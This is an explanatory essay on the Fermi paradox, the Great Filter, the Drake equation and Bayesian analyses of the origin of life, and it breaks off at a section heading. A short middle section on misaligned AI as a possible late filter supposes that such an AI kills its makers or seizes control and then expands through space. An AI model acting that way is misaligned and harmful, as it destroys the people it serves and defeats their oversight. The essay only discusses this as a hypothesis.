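# The Fermi Paradox, the Great Filter and What They Imply about AI

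## From Fermi's question to the Great Filter

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that the Milky Way has produced other technological civilizations and the lack of any evidence for them. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars and is about 10 billion years old, and many scientists have argued that a good number of those stars should have produced civilizations, some much older than ours. Few astronomers dispute the lack of evidence, which is called the Fermi observation, but they disagree about the explanation. Life may almost never start, or civilizations may stay at home or destroy themselves. A more recent suggestion is that they may destroy themselves by building artificial intelligence they cannot control.

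The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it very unlikely that a given piece of lifeless matter will become a civilization that spreads visibly through space. Where the filter lies matters even to people with no interest in aliens, because part of it may still be ahead of us.

### A lunch in 1950

The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi because of a remark he made over lunch. Several versions of the story were circulating by the 1980s. *Where Is Everybody?*, a 1985 Los Alamos report by Eric Jones, printed letters from the three surviving witnesses, the physicists Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York.

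On the walk to lunch, the group talked about flying saucers, and Konopinski brought up a *New Yorker* cartoon that blamed them for the disappearance of the city's trash cans. Fermi called this a very reasonable theory because it accounted for two separate phenomena. Later, at the table, he asked unprompted, "Where is everybody?" Everyone laughed because they understood that he meant extraterrestrials. The cartoon ran on May 20, 1950, so Jones dates the lunch to that summer, though York guessed 1951.

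Fermi's meaning is harder to recover. York remembered that Fermi went on to estimate the probabilities of Earth-like planets, of life on them, and of humans given life, along with the likely duration of high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come "long ago and many times over". York remembered more vaguely that Fermi explained their absence by suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that civilizations might not last long enough to manage it.

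In *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, Gray (2016) uses these letters to argue that the name is a mistake. On his reading, Fermi doubted interstellar travel but not the existence of aliens. The claim that they do not exist came from Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980, and the phrase "Fermi's paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, 27 years after the lunch. Gray thinks Fermi's name lends the argument undeserved authority, and he cares partly because the argument has had practical consequences. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he cut off NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence in 1981.

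Gray's claims about who published what are well supported, but his claims about Fermi's opinions are weaker. His main evidence for them is York's recollection of Fermi's doubts about travel, and York told Jones that he was hazy about those remarks and that Jones should "probably discount them". Gray's excerpt also starts just after the sentence in which York says Fermi concluded that visitors were overdue, and that conclusion is most of the paradox.

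Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, replied that none of this history affects the problem. Astronomers also still use the name "planetary nebulae", though these objects have nothing to do with planets. He prefers a broader version of the problem, the "Great Silence", which is the absence of any detectable trace of other civilizations, including visits, anywhere in our past light cone.

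Our past light cone is the set of all places and times from which light, or anything slower, could have reached us by now. We see a star 50,000 light-years away as it was 50,000 years ago. If a civilization arose there 10,000 years ago, it is outside our past light cone, and we could not know of it however strong its signals were. The Fermi observation is therefore always about the past, and the farther away we look, the further back in time we see.

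### Settlers and self-copying machines

*An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975) begins with what Hart called Fact A: no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. Hart reasoned that if such beings existed elsewhere in the galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and settled the galaxy, as we have settled the Earth. Their absence from Earth would then imply that they do not exist. Hart knew that this argument was incomplete without considering other explanations for their absence, and he spent most of the paper on them.

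One possible answer to Fermi's question is that interstellar travel is infeasible. Hart argued against this by calculating how much fuel a ship would need if it cruised at 10% of the speed of light and turned a third of the energy of hydrogen fusion into motion. To speed up and later slow down, it would need about nine times its own weight in fuel, which he considered modest.

Aliens may also have been able to come but didn't, because they prefer contemplation, destroyed themselves first, or keep the Earth as a wildlife preserve. Hart's reply, the part of his paper that has lasted best, is that such an explanation has to hold for every civilization at every stage of its history. If the inhabitants of a planet around Vega had no interest in travel in 600,000 BC, their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently. Even if they never became interested, that would not explain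 why nobody came from Sirius or Altair.

Hart also found it hard to believe that other civilizations had not had time to reach us. He supposed that a civilization settles the hundred nearest stars, that those colonies send out ships of their own, and so on, so that the frontier advances at 10% of light speed. It would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if the colonists pause between trips for as long as a voyage takes. Other civilizations would still be on their way only if they had set out within the last 2 million years, which would be a coincidence, since that is one part in 5,000 of the galaxy's age.

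Supposing that visitors came and left does little to resolve the paradox either, because we would still have to explain why nobody else came and stayed in all the remaining time.

The demand that an explanation cover every civilization is harder to meet if there are thousands of them than if there are three. Hart partly admits this when he writes that one or two civilizations may have died in nuclear wars, but hardly every one of 10,000. Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, sets the threshold at about a hundred civilizations, a number he acknowledges is arbitrary. Hart therefore has a good case against a crowded galaxy but a much weaker one for his actual conclusion, that we are the first. Gray adds that the settlers would have to persist for millions or billions of years, about which Hart says little.

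Tipler's version of the argument used machines instead of settlers. According to *More Recent Developments*, a history of the idea, he held that any species interested in interstellar communication would eventually build a "self-replicating universal constructor", a machine that the mathematician John von Neumann had described in theory. Mounted on a rocket, it would become a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains that the home world does not have to build the whole fleet, because each star system supplies the material for the next generation. Gray quotes Tipler's estimate that such machines could explore or colonize the galaxy in less than 300 million years with the rockets of 1980. Tipler later told The Independent that probes that fly at 90% of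 light speed and take a century to copy themselves would spread at about one twenty-fifth of light speed, and would need some 3 million years to do the same.

Self-replicating probes change Hart's argument more than they may seem to, because a civilization no longer has to keep wanting to settle. It only has to want this long enough to launch one working probe, and it need not survive to see the result.

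All of these estimates are short next to the age of the galaxy. The simplest calculation needs no model. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so at 1% of light speed a crossing takes 100,000 ÷ 0.01 = 10 million years, which is 0.1% of 10 billion years. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) uses the same crossing time. A frontier can advance this slowly even if the ships are much faster, because colonists can stop for a long time between trips. In Prantzos's model, habitable planets lie about 31 light-years apart and ships fly at 15% of light speed, so each trip takes 206 years. If the frontier advances at 1% of light speed, each colony has some 2,900 years to prepare the next launch.

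| Assumption | Time | Share of the galaxy's age |
|---|---|---|
| Hart: frontier at 10% of light speed, no pauses | 650,000 years | 0.0065% |
| Prantzos: frontier at 1%, starting near the galaxy's center | 4 million years | 0.04% |
| Straight crossing at 1% | 10 million years | 0.1% |
| Prantzos: frontier at 0.1%, starting near the galaxy's center | 40 million years | 0.4% |
| Tipler: self-replicating probes on 1980 rockets | under 300 million years | under 3% |

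Ćirković notes that other civilizations should have had a head start. In 2001, the astronomer Charles Lineweaver calculated that the median age of Earth-like planets in the galaxy is 6.4 billion years, give or take 0.9 billion, which makes them almost 2 billion years older than the Earth on average. In that extra time, a spacecraft travelling at 1% of light speed could cross the galaxy about 200 times.

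The astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought other civilizations likely, and William Newman responded to both Hart and Tipler. In 1981, as Drake (1985) recounts, they modelled settlement as spreading like a diffusing gas, and so more slowly than Hart's steady frontier. In 1983 they argued against Tipler's self-replicating probes. A LessWrong post, *Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI*, summarizes their argument that a wise civilization would never build such probes, because a copying error might produce a strain that wipes out the home world or breaks every limit on its reproduction, like a cancer.

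The danger is plausible, but as an explanation of the Fermi observation it has the same weakness that Hart found in the wildlife preserve idea, which is that every civilization must always be wise. The worse the danger, the less room there is for even one lapse. If one careless civilization anywhere in the galaxy had released such a strain a hundred million years ago, it should be here by now. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, judges that the debate ended without a clear winner.

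### The Drake equation

Hart was arguing against people who expected a crowded galaxy, and they usually got there with a formula that the American astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961. It resembles the calculation that York remembered from the lunch. The Drake equation estimates the number N of civilizations in our galaxy that we could detect now:

$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

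- R<sub>*</sub> is the number of stars that form in the galaxy per year.
- f<sub>p</sub> is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- n<sub>e</sub> is the average number of planets suitable for life around each star that has planets.
- f<sub>l</sub> is the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears.
- f<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves.
- f<sub>c</sub> is the fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology.
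- L is the number of years for which such a species stays detectable.

The first six factors multiply to give the number of civilizations born per year. Multiplying a birth rate by an average duration gives the number alive at any one time, so a town with ten births a year and a life expectancy of 80 has about 800 people. L counts only the years in which a civilization is detectable, so a species that goes radio-silent after a century and lives on for a million years has an L of 100.

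Prantzos estimates the product of the three astronomical factors at 0.1 habitable planets per year, which he considers optimistic. If every such planet produced a civilization and each stayed detectable for 10,000 years, N would be 0.1 × 1 × 10,000 = 1,000. If only one planet in a thousand produced a civilization, N would be 1. Early users' estimates ranged from fewer than 100 civilizations to 2 million. The biological factors are highly uncertain, and *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) attributes the whole paradox to treating them as known.

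The formula also assumes that each civilization stays where it began. If a single civilization can fill the galaxy, N matters less than the probability that any given star produces one that spreads.

### Hanson's filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, asked that question and listed the steps along the way, with a warning that the list was incomplete:

1. the right star system, with organic chemistry
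2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
9. a "colonization explosion"

Biologists have a plausible story for each step up to the eighth, and technological optimists have one for the ninth. Hanson argues that these stories cannot all be right. He puts the number of stars in our past universe at a billion trillion, or 10<sup>21</sup>, and as far as we can see, none of them has led to step 9. If the chance per star were 10<sup>-20</sup>, we should expect about ten such explosions, and the probability of seeing none would be e<sup>-10</sup>, about 1 in 22,000. The true chance is probably nearer 10<sup>-21</sup> or below, so at least one step must be far harder than its story suggests.

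Hanson's calculation limits only the number of expanding civilizations, which keep settling new star systems or galaxies, whether their members are biological or machines. A great many quiet civilizations, which do not expand, do not last, or do not visibly change their surroundings, could exist without our knowing. Hanson doubts that a civilization would stay quiet, because a few dissenters are enough to start an expansion and competition favors those who use more resources. But he says this holds only if the society leaves its members free enough to act on their disagreements.

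The observation constrains only the product of all the steps. If one star in a trillion reaches our stage, then a billion civilizations have stood where we stand, and the chance of getting from here to step 9 can hardly be better than one in a billion. If only one star in 10<sup>21</sup> gets this far, the observation puts no such limit on the rest of the way. Hence the interest in where the filter lies. An early filter is one that lies before humanity's present stage, and a late filter is one that comes after it. In *Where Are They* the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the same choice: the filter may be behind us, or ahead of us in the coming millennia or even decades. Every improbable step behind us is one we need not fear ahead, at least not on account of the empty sky. (Nuclear war is as dangerous as it is, whatever happened to the first cells.)

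How far should the Fermi observation move anyone's opinion? Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{probability of the evidence if A is true}}{\text{probability of the evidence if B is true}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out 80% confident that there is no filter and gives 10% each to an early and a late one. Without a filter, a sky as empty as ours would have a probability of 1 in 1,000; with either kind of filter, it is practically certain. Seeing the empty sky therefore multiplies the odds of a late filter against no filter by 1,000, from 1:8 to 125:1. The odds of a late filter against an early one stay at 1:1, because an empty sky is equally likely with either. This person's probability of a late filter still rises from 10% to about 50%, so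 Hanson's alarm makes sense on these numbers. Telling an early filter from a late one takes other evidence, about how hard the past steps were and how dangerous the next ones are (some philosophers argue that our existence as observers is evidence too).

### A filter that might spread

In 1998, Hanson mentioned late filters such as nuclear war and ecological collapse. A newer candidate is misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. The fear is that a sufficiently capable one would kill its makers or take control from them. Ivliev describes the astronomer Michael Garrett's proposal that AI develops so fast that it acts as the Great Filter before a civilization has securely settled more than one planet.

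AI is a weaker candidate for the Great Filter than nuclear war in one respect. A war that killed everyone would leave nobody to build starships, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist and could spread through space itself. Tipler's probes could carry on without their makers, and Hanson's picture of the colonization explosion included self-reproducing machine intelligences that weigh less than a kilogram. Sagan and Newman feared a machine that would destroy its home world and then consume everything else within reach. From another star, that would look like any other expanding civilization, and step 9, the colonization explosion, would have happened.

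A misaligned AI that destroyed the civilization that built it might still expand into space itself. Misaligned AI can therefore explain the Fermi observation only if such AIs nearly always fail to expand, break down, or spread in a way we cannot see.

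## How uncertain the Drake equation's factors are

If we had no good reason to expect many alien civilizations, we don't need AI or anything else that destroys civilizations to explain why we see none. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that we had no such reason. People came to expect many civilizations by multiplying single best guesses for each factor in the Drake equation, which hides how likely it is that at least one factor is tiny.

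### Nine unknown factors

Their toy case shows the effect. Suppose that nine factors multiply together to give the chance that a star produces a civilization, and that all anyone knows about each factor is that it lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1. Nine of those multiply to one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold 100 civilizations, and the chance that it holds none is

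$$(1 - 10^{-9})^{10^{11}} \approx e^{-100} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-44}$$

If we draw each of the nine factors at random from its range, calculate the chance of an empty galaxy from those values, and repeat this many times, the average chance is 21.45%. Using only a best guess for each factor underestimates that chance by more than 42 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), making an unremarkable outcome look impossible.

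The expected number of civilizations is 100 in both calculations, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But half of all draws give fewer than nine civilizations, and a few draws with thousands raise the average to 100.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *SSC Journal Club*, gives a simpler version. God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but anyone who saw an empty sky would conclude that the coin had landed tails rather than call it a paradox.

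### Two ways to fill in the ranges

For the real Drake equation, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord needed ranges in place of best guesses, and they got them in two ways.

They first used disagreement among experts as a stand-in for uncertainty. Published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, run from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them are above 100. Anyone who takes one of those at face value has a Fermi paradox. The three researchers instead took the published estimates apart, drew a value for each factor at random from everything that anyone had proposed for it, and multiplied the draws, many times over. The resulting mean is 53 million civilizations and the median is 100. Even so, 30% of the draws give fewer than one civilization per galaxy, and 10% give fewer than 10<sup>-10</sup>, which would probably leave us alone in the observable universe. (Here N is an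 expected number, so the exact chance of an empty galaxy is e<sup>-N</sup>. Counting the draws below 1 gives nearly the same answer.)

The 10% figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.2% to 20%, because it depends on a few very low estimates. At least one of these, Tipler's, should be excluded because he derived it from the absence of alien probes. That absence is part of the Fermi observation, so updating his estimate on the observation would count the same evidence twice. But people who think aliens are very rare seldom publish Drake estimates, which biases the collection toward higher values.

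For their second method, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord judged for themselves how uncertain each factor is:

| Factor | Distribution |
|---|---|
| R<sub>*</sub>, stars formed per year | log-uniform, 1 to 100 |
| f<sub>p</sub>, fraction with planets | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| n<sub>e</sub>, habitable planets per system | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| f<sub>l</sub>, fraction on which life appears | from a log-normal rate: median 1 origin of life per planet, standard deviation 50 orders of magnitude |
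| f<sub>i</sub>, fraction that evolve intelligence | log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 |
| f<sub>c</sub>, fraction that become detectable | log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 |
| L, years detectable | log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion |

"Log-uniform" means every power of ten in the range gets the same weight, so L is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 years as between 1 billion and 10 billion. "Log-normal" means the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve.

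With these ranges, the mean is 27 million civilizations, but the median is 0.32. The chance that we are alone is 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

### Why the origin of life dominates

One row of that table does nearly all the work. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord treat the origin of life as a chance event that happens at some rate λ per unit of volume and time, in a volume V of suitable chemicals, over a time t. The fraction of planets on which it happens at least once is

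$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}$$

If λVt is large, almost every habitable planet develops life. If it is small, f<sub>l</sub> is about equal to λVt, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The available time could be anything from 10 million to 10 billion years, a range of three orders of magnitude. The volume is more uncertain, because the reactions might work throughout an ocean or only in a thin film near a heat source, and its estimated range spans at least 20 orders of magnitude. The rate λ is far more uncertain still. When a process requires many parts to fall into the right order by chance, the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of parts. RNA has four kinds of building block, so there are about 10<sup>18</sup> possible sequences 30 blocks long and about 10<sup>180</sup> sequences 300 blocks long. Without knowing whether the simplest self-copying molecule needs 30 blocks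 or 300, or how many of the sequences would work, we cannot estimate the rate to within a hundred orders of magnitude.

Their illustration is protein folding. If a moderately large protein folded by trying arrangements at random, it would need more than 10<sup>200</sup> times the age of the universe to find its folded shape. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do. Evolution could not have helped in this way before life began, though some unknown chemistry may have provided a similar shortcut.

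They also count only life that can evolve much further. All known life stores its genes in DNA and translates them into proteins, but a simpler system based on RNA probably came first. If life on most planets where it starts never gets past a similarly simple system, life could be common and complex life almost nonexistent.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives the rate at which life begins an uncertainty of 200 orders of magnitude, which is about two standard deviations of 50 orders of magnitude on either side of the median. The median is one origin of life per planet, a high rate that makes it harder to reach the paper's conclusion that we may well be alone.

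A rough calculation shows where the 38% comes from. If life always appeared, the other six factors would typically give about 3,000 civilizations per galaxy, or 10<sup>3.5</sup>. To bring that down to 10<sup>-10</sup>, the origin of life has to be 13.5 orders of magnitude rarer than once per planet. The estimate for the origin of life has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so this is only 0.27 standard deviations below the middle, and 39% of a bell curve lies lower than that. Raising the middle by 10 orders of magnitude would reduce the figure only to about 32%. When they set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, they still found a 41% chance that the galaxy is otherwise empty and a 32% chance that the observable universe is.

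### Adding the empty sky

None of these percentages takes any account of the fact that we have looked and found nothing. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* adds that fact with Bayes' rule, in four versions that differ in what "nothing" means:

| Observation | Mean N | Median N | Alone in galaxy | Alone in observable universe | Median f<sub>l</sub> | Median L (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
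| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 2.5 million | 0.19 | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| None within 59 light-years | 78,000 | 0.0048 | 57% | 42% | 3.1 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in surveyed galaxies | 19 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>-15</sup> | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10<sup>-19</sup> | 900,000 |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 0.072 | 8.1 × 10<sup>-35</sup> | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10<sup>-38</sup> | 1 million |

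We learn little about how common civilizations are by checking 1,000 of the galaxy's roughly 300 billion stars, because we would expect to find one in such a sample only if the galaxy held about 300 million.

The next version uses the distance from which our own ordinary radio emissions could be detected, about 59 light-years. If civilizations lie scattered at random, the chance that none is closer than a distance d is

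$$e^{-x}, \quad x = \frac{4\pi}{3} \cdot \frac{N}{V_{MW}} \cdot d^3$$

where V<sub>MW</sub> is the volume of the galaxy and x is the average number of civilizations within d. The preprint prints 1 − e<sup>-x</sup>, but that is the chance of having at least one neighbor. It would make an empty neighborhood evidence for a crowded galaxy, and the results in the table move the other way, so this looks like a misprint.

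The third version uses an infrared survey of about 100,000 galaxies, which found none where a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. The calculation assumes a 50% chance that using this much starlight is possible and, if it is, a 1% chance that any given civilization achieves it. If it is impossible, finding no such galaxies is not evidence that we are alone. The survey can therefore at most double the odds that we are alone, and the calculated increase is close to that limit.

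Only Hart's argument, that settlers should have arrived by now, makes it close to certain that we are alone in the galaxy, with a probability put at 99.6%. That figure is also the least trustworthy. Under the preprint's settlement formula, the chance of an empty neighborhood is at least two-thirds however many civilizations there are, so finding ours empty could not raise the probability that we are alone from 52% to 99.6%. The higher figure presumably comes from one of the alternative models in the supplement.

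It also assumes that we would know if settlers had come. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord allow for the possibility that every civilization is invisible to us for some shared reason. If the probability of this is 20%, the same update raises 52% to only about 84%. The strength of the evidence from missing settlers therefore depends on how likely it is that civilizations are invisible to us, which the Drake equation doesn't help us estimate.

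### Which factor takes the blame

Seeing no sign of other civilizations lowers the estimate of every factor, but by very different amounts. In the table, the median for f<sub>l</sub> drops by a factor of between 7 and about 10<sup>37</sup>, while the median for L falls by at most a little more than half. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord conclude that the improbable step is probably behind us, at the origin of life, and that the Fermi observation is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

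This is because the observation rules out combinations of factors that multiply to a large N. In the combinations that remain, the factor with the widest range is the most likely to be extremely small. L can fall from its median of a million years to a minimum of 100 years, a factor of 10,000, whereas f<sub>l</sub> can fall by a factor of 100.

The empty sky still favors neither an early filter nor a late one. But these distributions give us a reason to consider an early filter far more likely than a late one of comparable strength before we take the empty sky into account.

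According to the paper, its conclusion fails if either of two things happens. Scientists could narrow the uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude, so that it no longer exceeds the uncertainty about L. Or f<sub>c</sub>, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, could turn out to be radically uncertain too.

The second condition is important, though it is mentioned only briefly. The settlement formula uses N only in the ratio N/L, the number of civilizations born per year. L cancels out, so the settlement update could not have lowered L whatever anyone had observed, and its median stays at a million years. A disaster that strikes civilizations before they can settle other stars would have to enter through f<sub>c</sub>, which the model lets vary by a factor of only 100. The finding that the explanation does not lie in the future is therefore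 largely a result of the narrow range assumed for f<sub>c</sub>.

That decision has some merit. Hart's requirement that an explanation cover every civilization also applies to disasters, and it is hard to see why wars or political failures would spare no more than one civilization in a billion. The exponential arithmetic that makes the chemistry so uncertain has no obvious counterpart in politics. It might have one in technology, if every civilization eventually makes the same discovery and none can survive it.

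### Objections to the life factor

Critics have concentrated on f<sub>l</sub>, and they are right that the result for the observable universe depends on it. If f<sub>l</sub> is given a log-uniform range like its neighboring factors, from 0.01 to 1, and everything else stays the same, multiplying the lowest permitted value of every factor gives N = 10<sup>-7</sup> civilizations per galaxy, or at least a thousand in the observable universe. The chance of an empty galaxy also falls, from 52% to about 20%.

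Critics of the range of 200 orders of magnitude complain that its standard deviation of 50 was not derived from anything, and that random protein folding is a poor guide to early life, which may have relied on unidentified catalysts. Both complaints are fair. But an unidentified catalyst is a reason to think that life might start easily, and the model already gives that possibility half its weight. Restoring the paradox would require showing that life cannot be very rare. A range of only two orders of magnitude assumes that life starts on at least one planet in a hundred, and that floor needs evidence too. Its defenders cite how early life appeared on Earth, but the weight of this evidence is disputed.

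Another objection is that four of the equation's seven factors are fractions, which can be arbitrarily small but never exceed 1, so widening their ranges nearly always makes an empty universe more probable. This can produce absurd results. If chemists discovered a second, very different way for life to begin, a modeller might widen the range for f<sub>l</sub> to reflect the added uncertainty, and the estimated chance of life would fall even though there were more ways for it to start.

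Defenders reply that the lopsidedness is real, because a paradox requires every factor to be safely above some minimum, and a single factor below its minimum removes it. That answers the general complaint but not the example of the second route. The rates of separate routes to life add up, so the total is at least as high as the fastest route's rate, and life is rare only if every route is slow. With two fully independent routes, each as uncertain as the one in the model, the chance of an empty observable universe would fall from 39% on the rough calculation above to 0.39 × 0.39, or about 15%. With three it would be about 6%. The routes would not be fully independent, since all of them must assemble large molecules without help from evolution, but a single bell curve probably still overstates the chance that life is extremely rare.

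Even a critic's 20% chance of an empty galaxy is far higher than 10<sup>-44</sup>, and too high for an empty galaxy to seem paradoxical. The critics' version is harder to reconcile with what we see beyond our galaxy. If the observable universe has to contain thousands of civilizations, and if civilizations can travel between galaxies or visibly remake them, we need some other explanation for why we see none of them.

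### What was dissolved

The paper's title is also disputed. Alexander thinks it is fully justified and calls the paradox "done, solved, kaput". Other readers object that Fermi asked where everybody is, and that this question remains open because some factor in our universe must be very small and the calculation does not identify it or explain why it is small. Some add that the answer dates back to Hart's paper, and that no serious astronomer ever confused a mean with a probability.

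Much of this disagreement is about the word "paradox". Wide uncertainty removes the paradox if the word means a clash between what we had good reason to expect and what we see, because the expectation was never justified, but if it means an unanswered question, the question remains. The model's probabilities describe how confident we should be about this universe, just as a doctor can give a 30% chance that a particular patient has a disease. Another complaint, that the model describes a lottery among imaginary universes when we live in just one, misreads those probabilities.

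The published record suggests that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's argument was new. Most of the estimates they collected would make an empty galaxy extremely unlikely, and people responded by proposing that aliens deliberately avoid contact with us, as if we were in a zoo, or that all civilizations destroy themselves. Those explanations may still be true, but we can no longer argue that some explanation of this kind must be, so each now needs its own evidence.

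### Wider ignorance

The physicist Max Tegmark assumed even less knowledge and suggested a log-uniform distribution for the distance between neighboring civilizations, which makes each power of ten equally likely. The galaxy's radius is about 10<sup>21</sup> meters, and the observable universe's is about 10<sup>27</sup>. Once we rule out neighbors within the galaxy, only six powers of ten remain within the observable universe, compared with an unlimited number beyond it. We are therefore probably alone in the observable universe.

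Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, objects that a range with no lower end gives strange results. Physics suggests a lower limit, because the observable universe has only about e<sup>3 × 10<sup>122</sup></sup> possible configurations, and an event that needs exactly one of them is about as improbable as anything can be. But spreading belief evenly over the powers of ten down to that limit leaves a probability of only about 10<sup>-122</sup> that anyone else exists in the observable universe. No evidence could change the mind of someone who believed this, because even if aliens landed, a hallucination would always be the more likely explanation.

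His remedy is to be uncertain about the number of conditions that intelligence requires. If each condition has an even chance of holding, 10 conditions give a probability of about one in a thousand and 100 give one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Lacki assigns equal weight to each power of ten in the number of conditions, so that between 10 and 100 is as likely as between 100 and 1,000. Writing P for the chance that a planet produces intelligence, he spreads belief evenly over

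$$\Pi = \ln(1 - \ln P)$$

There are about 4.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> rocky planets in our past light cone, so we are probably not alone if P is above one in that number, which corresponds to Π between 0 and 3.9. The chance that others exist then depends on where the scale ends. Lacki ends it at a Π of about 22, based on the number of possible genomes, and gets 18%. If the scale is instead based on the number of configurations of the universe, it ends at 282 and the chance is 3.9 ÷ 282, or 1.4%. His other assumptions give chances as high as 47%.

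So the probability that the observable universe is otherwise empty is about 10% if we resample the estimates in the literature, 38% on Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's own ranges, 82% on Lacki's main assumptions, and practically 100% on a log-uniform scale that runs to the limits of physics. The differences come from how small a probability each author was willing to consider, not from observations or experiments, and none of these figures measures how common aliens are. But all four support the weaker claim that an empty sky should not astonish us, even the one built from the optimists' own estimates.

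Our uncertainty about the factors is a less reliable guide to where the filter lies. Lacki points out that if the probability of intelligence could be as small as his scale allows, so could the probability of going from intelligence to starflight. Such a wide range for a future step would undo the case for an early filter. We need evidence about each step to decide whether the origin of life deserves a range of a hundred orders of magnitude and our own future a range of only a few. For the origin of life, that evidence begins with Earth, the only planet where we know life arose.

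## What life's early start on Earth shows

Earth had liquid water by about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest generally accepted evidence of life, from the Dresser Formation in Western Australia, is 3.48 billion years old according to *Beyond the Drake Equation* (2023), and more disputed evidence goes back 4.1 or 4.2 billion years. Many scientists have taken this quick start to mean that abiogenesis, the origin of life from lifeless matter, is easy, because an improbable event should have taken much longer. If they are right, the origin of life is not the Great Filter.

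Nobody could have observed a very late start to life on Earth. Evolution took roughly 4 billion years to get from the first cells to people who can work out when life began, and the Earth may stay habitable for people for only another billion. If evolution always takes that long, every planet with observers had an early start, even if life begins on only one planet in a trillion.

### The most an early start can prove

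Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how much evidence survives this selection effect. Their model uses the same constant-rate formula as *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, with λ now counted per planet per billion years, so the chance that life has started by time t is 1 − e<sup>-λt</sup>. Let t be the delay between the first suitable conditions on Earth and the first trace of life, and let T be the latest start that would still have left time for observers to evolve. Observers exist only where life began before T. Among those planets, the fraction where life began as quickly as it did here is

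$$P(\text{start by } t \mid \lambda) = \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}$$

If λ is large, both exponentials are close to 0 and the fraction is about 1. If λ is very small, the fraction is about λt ÷ λT = t/T. If an event that rare happened before T, it almost certainly happened only once and was equally likely to happen at any moment, so the chance that it happened before t is t/T. The fraction always lies between t/T and 1, so an early start can never favor a fast rate over a slow one by more than a factor of T/t.

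Suppose that life appeared 0.2 billion years after the first oceans and that observers need 3 billion years to evolve. For observers to exist today, life had to start within 4.4 − 3 = 1.4 billion years of the first oceans, so its early start favors a fast rate by at most 1.4 ÷ 0.2, or 7 to 1. Evidence of that strength would move someone from even odds to 87.5% confidence that life starts easily, but someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against would still be at about 143 to 1 against.

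The limit t/T doesn't depend on λ, so an early start counts equally against a rate of one origin per million planets and a rate of one per observable universe, and can't help us choose between them.

### How much depends on the prior

Spiegel and Turner tried several sets of dates. If life appeared within 200 million years of suitable conditions and observers need only 1 billion years to evolve, the odds in favor of a fast rate are 15 to 1. If the first trace of life came 800 million years after suitable conditions and observers need 3.1 billion years, the odds are 1.1 to 1, which is practically no evidence. They got a decisive 300 to 1 only by assuming that life took 10 million years to appear, and they knew of no direct evidence for that.

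Spiegel and Turner then combined the 15-to-1 case with three priors, or ways to spread belief over possible rates before seeing the evidence. One treats all values of λ up to 1,000 per billion years as equally likely, which makes a slow rate almost impossible. Another treats all average waiting times as equally likely, which makes a fast rate almost impossible. With either prior, the early start hardly changed the answer. The third, which they prefer, gives equal weight to each tenfold range of rates between 0.001 and 1,000 per billion years. With this prior, the early start lowered the probability of a rate below one per billion years from 50% to about 12%.

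The bottom of that range is arbitrary, though. If it is lowered to 10<sup>-22</sup> per billion years, which corresponds to roughly one origin of life in the observable universe, the same formula gives a probability of about 40% that the rate is below one per billion years.

In an influential 2002 estimate, Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded with 95% confidence that the probability of abiogenesis on a planet like ours is above 13%. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, found the evidence far from conclusive. Spiegel and Turner explain that the difference comes from Lineweaver and Davis's implicit prior, which in effect treated every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. That prior gives a probability below one in a thousand only a 0.1% chance before any evidence is considered.

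### Adding the date of our own arrival
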